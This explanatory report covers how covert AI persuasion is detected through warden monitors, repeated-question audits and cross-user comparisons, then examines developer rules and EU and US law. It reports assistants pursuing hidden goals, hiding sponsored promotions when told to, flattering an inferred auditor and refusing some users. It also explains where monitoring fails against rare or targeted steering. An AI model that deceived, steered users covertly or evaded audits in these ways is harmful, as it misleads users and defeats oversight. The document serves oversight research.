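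A weak warden may be good enough. In simulations where language models played the users, assistants with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. However, instructing the simulated users to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens.

Wachowiak and colleagues used ordinary models as the adversaries, not models trained to evade a warden. A warden has access only to the conversation, so it would have trouble detecting that an assistant had left out a better savings account. The user also has to let another system read everything, including conversations about money or health. The researchers suggest running the warden on the user's own device to protect privacy.

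### Comparing answers from outside

A chatbot can persuade someone only through what it shows or tells them. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion must therefore appear in the chatbot's replies, where outside auditors could find it. An auditor can compare thousands of replies, far more than a user sees in their own conversations.

One approach is to ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this:

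1. Ask a set of questions on a sensitive topic many times, and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the average answers from the two dates are.
4. Shuffle the answers between the dates many times. If shuffling rarely produces averages as different as the real ones, the change probably isn't random variation.

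Kröger and Barkett simulated the passage of time by changing the system prompt, and the method correctly identified whether the prompt had changed in 95–100% of cases. In one set of tests, the new prompt made the model believe in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this. Accuracy in that set was 98–100%, even though the test questions were about politics in general, not the theory. So a prompt can measurably change a model's answers even when it tells the model to be subtle.

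The test detects change rather than bias, so it would miss a slant that had been there from the beginning. Earlier work also found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger the test. Frequent monitoring produces false alarms too. At the usual 5% threshold, an auditor checking 20 unchanged topics every week would expect one false alarm a week (20 × 0.05), so they would need a stricter threshold or a person to read the answers.

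Auditors can also compare what different users receive on the same day. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with 7,500 conversations on six systems, randomly assigning each simulated user a political identity. On abortion, the GPT model engaged with everyone and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six agreed with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so some systems' restraint on abortion was specific to the topic.

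An audit that counted only the answers would have missed the refusals. None of these differences shows that a company wanted to change anyone's mind. Larger audits are becoming practical because AI can run the test accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each account an age, a home city, an education level and one of nine political types.

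### What an audit can miss

A chatbot may give an auditor different answers than it gives an ordinary user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker revealed about themselves. They measured how often a model's answers to the 500 most partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

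| Who was asking | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) |
|---|---|
| No one identified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When asked to describe the unidentified person, the models usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They also predicted that this person would want a Democratic-leaning answer. Agreeing with people can hide steering toward a fixed objective, because a single questionnaire can't distinguish the two. Auditors would do better to write ordinary messages as if they were many different kinds of users.

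Rare steering is harder to catch. The stealth assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who sampled 20 similar conversations would have a 50% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966²⁰), and one who sampled 100 would have a 97% chance. But a single mention is weak evidence of steering, since an ordinary assistant might also bring up basic income when discussing jobs and AI. The auditor would have to know which subject to count, then show that it came up more often than it would with an ordinary assistant.

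Steering aimed at particular users is even harder to detect. If an operator gave its assistant a hidden instruction for 1% of accounts, an audit with 100 randomly chosen test accounts would have a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). An auditor who averaged results across users could also miss steering. The stealth assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so its average slant could be small.

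Detecting an omission requires a comparison. If the budgeting app never mentions a rival's account, no sentence in its reply looks suspicious. An auditor could send the same request to the underlying model without the operator's system prompt and see whether the rival appears. This wouldn't work if the developer had trained the preference into the model. The auditor would then need access to training records or an employee willing to disclose what was done.

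### What developers promise and what they test

Developers can see the prompts and training data that auditors can't, and the largest have published rules on manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and this covers every product built on them. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention manipulation.

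OpenAI separately commits to being open about the important rules behind a model's behavior, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages other operators to do the same but doesn't require it. It generally gives operators wide freedom, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors. Competition is a weak check on hidden steering, because users can't leave over an instruction they don't know about.

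OpenAI also restricts a model's own agenda more tightly than an operator's. *Our approach to the model spec* says that models should not pursue even the goal of benefiting humanity on their own. They should follow instructions in a set order of authority, with operators ranked above users.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators limit and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign of manipulation. This resembles the earlier test of whether an assistant could tell the user its real reason.

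These are statements of what models should do, and there is less evidence of what they actually do. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, reported that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of test cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the document, or fewer than three per part on average. Most prompts are simple everyday requests, another OpenAI model grades the responses, and there is no separate score for manipulation. The 87% result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an instruction to favour a sponsor.

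The experiments described earlier are more direct evidence. Salvi and colleagues found that leading models hid their promotion of sponsored books from shoppers when told to. Most of the models asked to argue for conspiracy theories did so. Telling a model to be accurate limits the second problem, but a developer can't count on every operator to do that.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in treating manipulation as a danger to measure before release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold in the company's safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for this partly through the experiments on Gemini by Akbulut and colleagues.

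A threshold for severe harm would not cover most of the steering described here. For example, an assistant needs no unusual ability to move a few thousand customers into a slightly worse savings account. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks and instead addressed it through the Model Spec and its usage policies.

### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulation by AI outright. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques has several conditions, all of which must hold:

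- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior substantially, by making them noticeably less able to reach an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, recognize physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

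A hidden political instruction like the one in the eight-week experiment would probably meet the condition on deceptive techniques, since the assistant conceals why it raises the subject. The other conditions are much harder to meet. The effect on votes was so small and uncertain that a regulator would struggle to show that anyone decided differently. It is also unclear whether coming to support or oppose basic income is a significant harm. A regulator might do better to argue that swinging an election harms a whole group of people, but that would be hard to prove.

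An undisclosed sponsor is more likely to change decisions, as the shopping experiments showed. The main obstacle to applying the AI Act is then proving significant harm. Choosing a different novel would not qualify, but putting retirement savings into a fund with ruinous fees might. For the ordinary cases in between, EU consumer law is more useful because it already prohibits hidden advertising without requiring such proof.

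Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This kind of disclosure made no difference in the experiments. The EU's rules on political advertising require more disclosure, including the sponsor's name, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules don't govern chatbots. The two researchers suggest requiring chatbots to disclose their persuasive intent and instructions as well. Because an operator could lie about these, they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

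### Rules in the United States

American consumer-protection law deals more easily with a hidden sponsor than with a hidden political aim. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. An omission can count as deception if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. The commission's endorsement guides also call for disclosure when payment or another connection might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. A company whose budgeting app presented a paid recommendation as impartial advice would therefore be taking a legal risk. These rules mostly wouldn't cover an operator that had nothing to sell but slipped arguments for basic income into conversations.

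Newer state laws cover companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to periodically remind both adults and children that a companion isn't human.

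These laws rely heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a banner saying so had no detectable effect on how people saw a flattering chatbot or how much the chatbot influenced them. A reminder to take a break might do more, because it interrupts a long session. But neither state's reminders would stop a companion chatbot from answering an adult's goodbye with a hint that it had one more thing to say.
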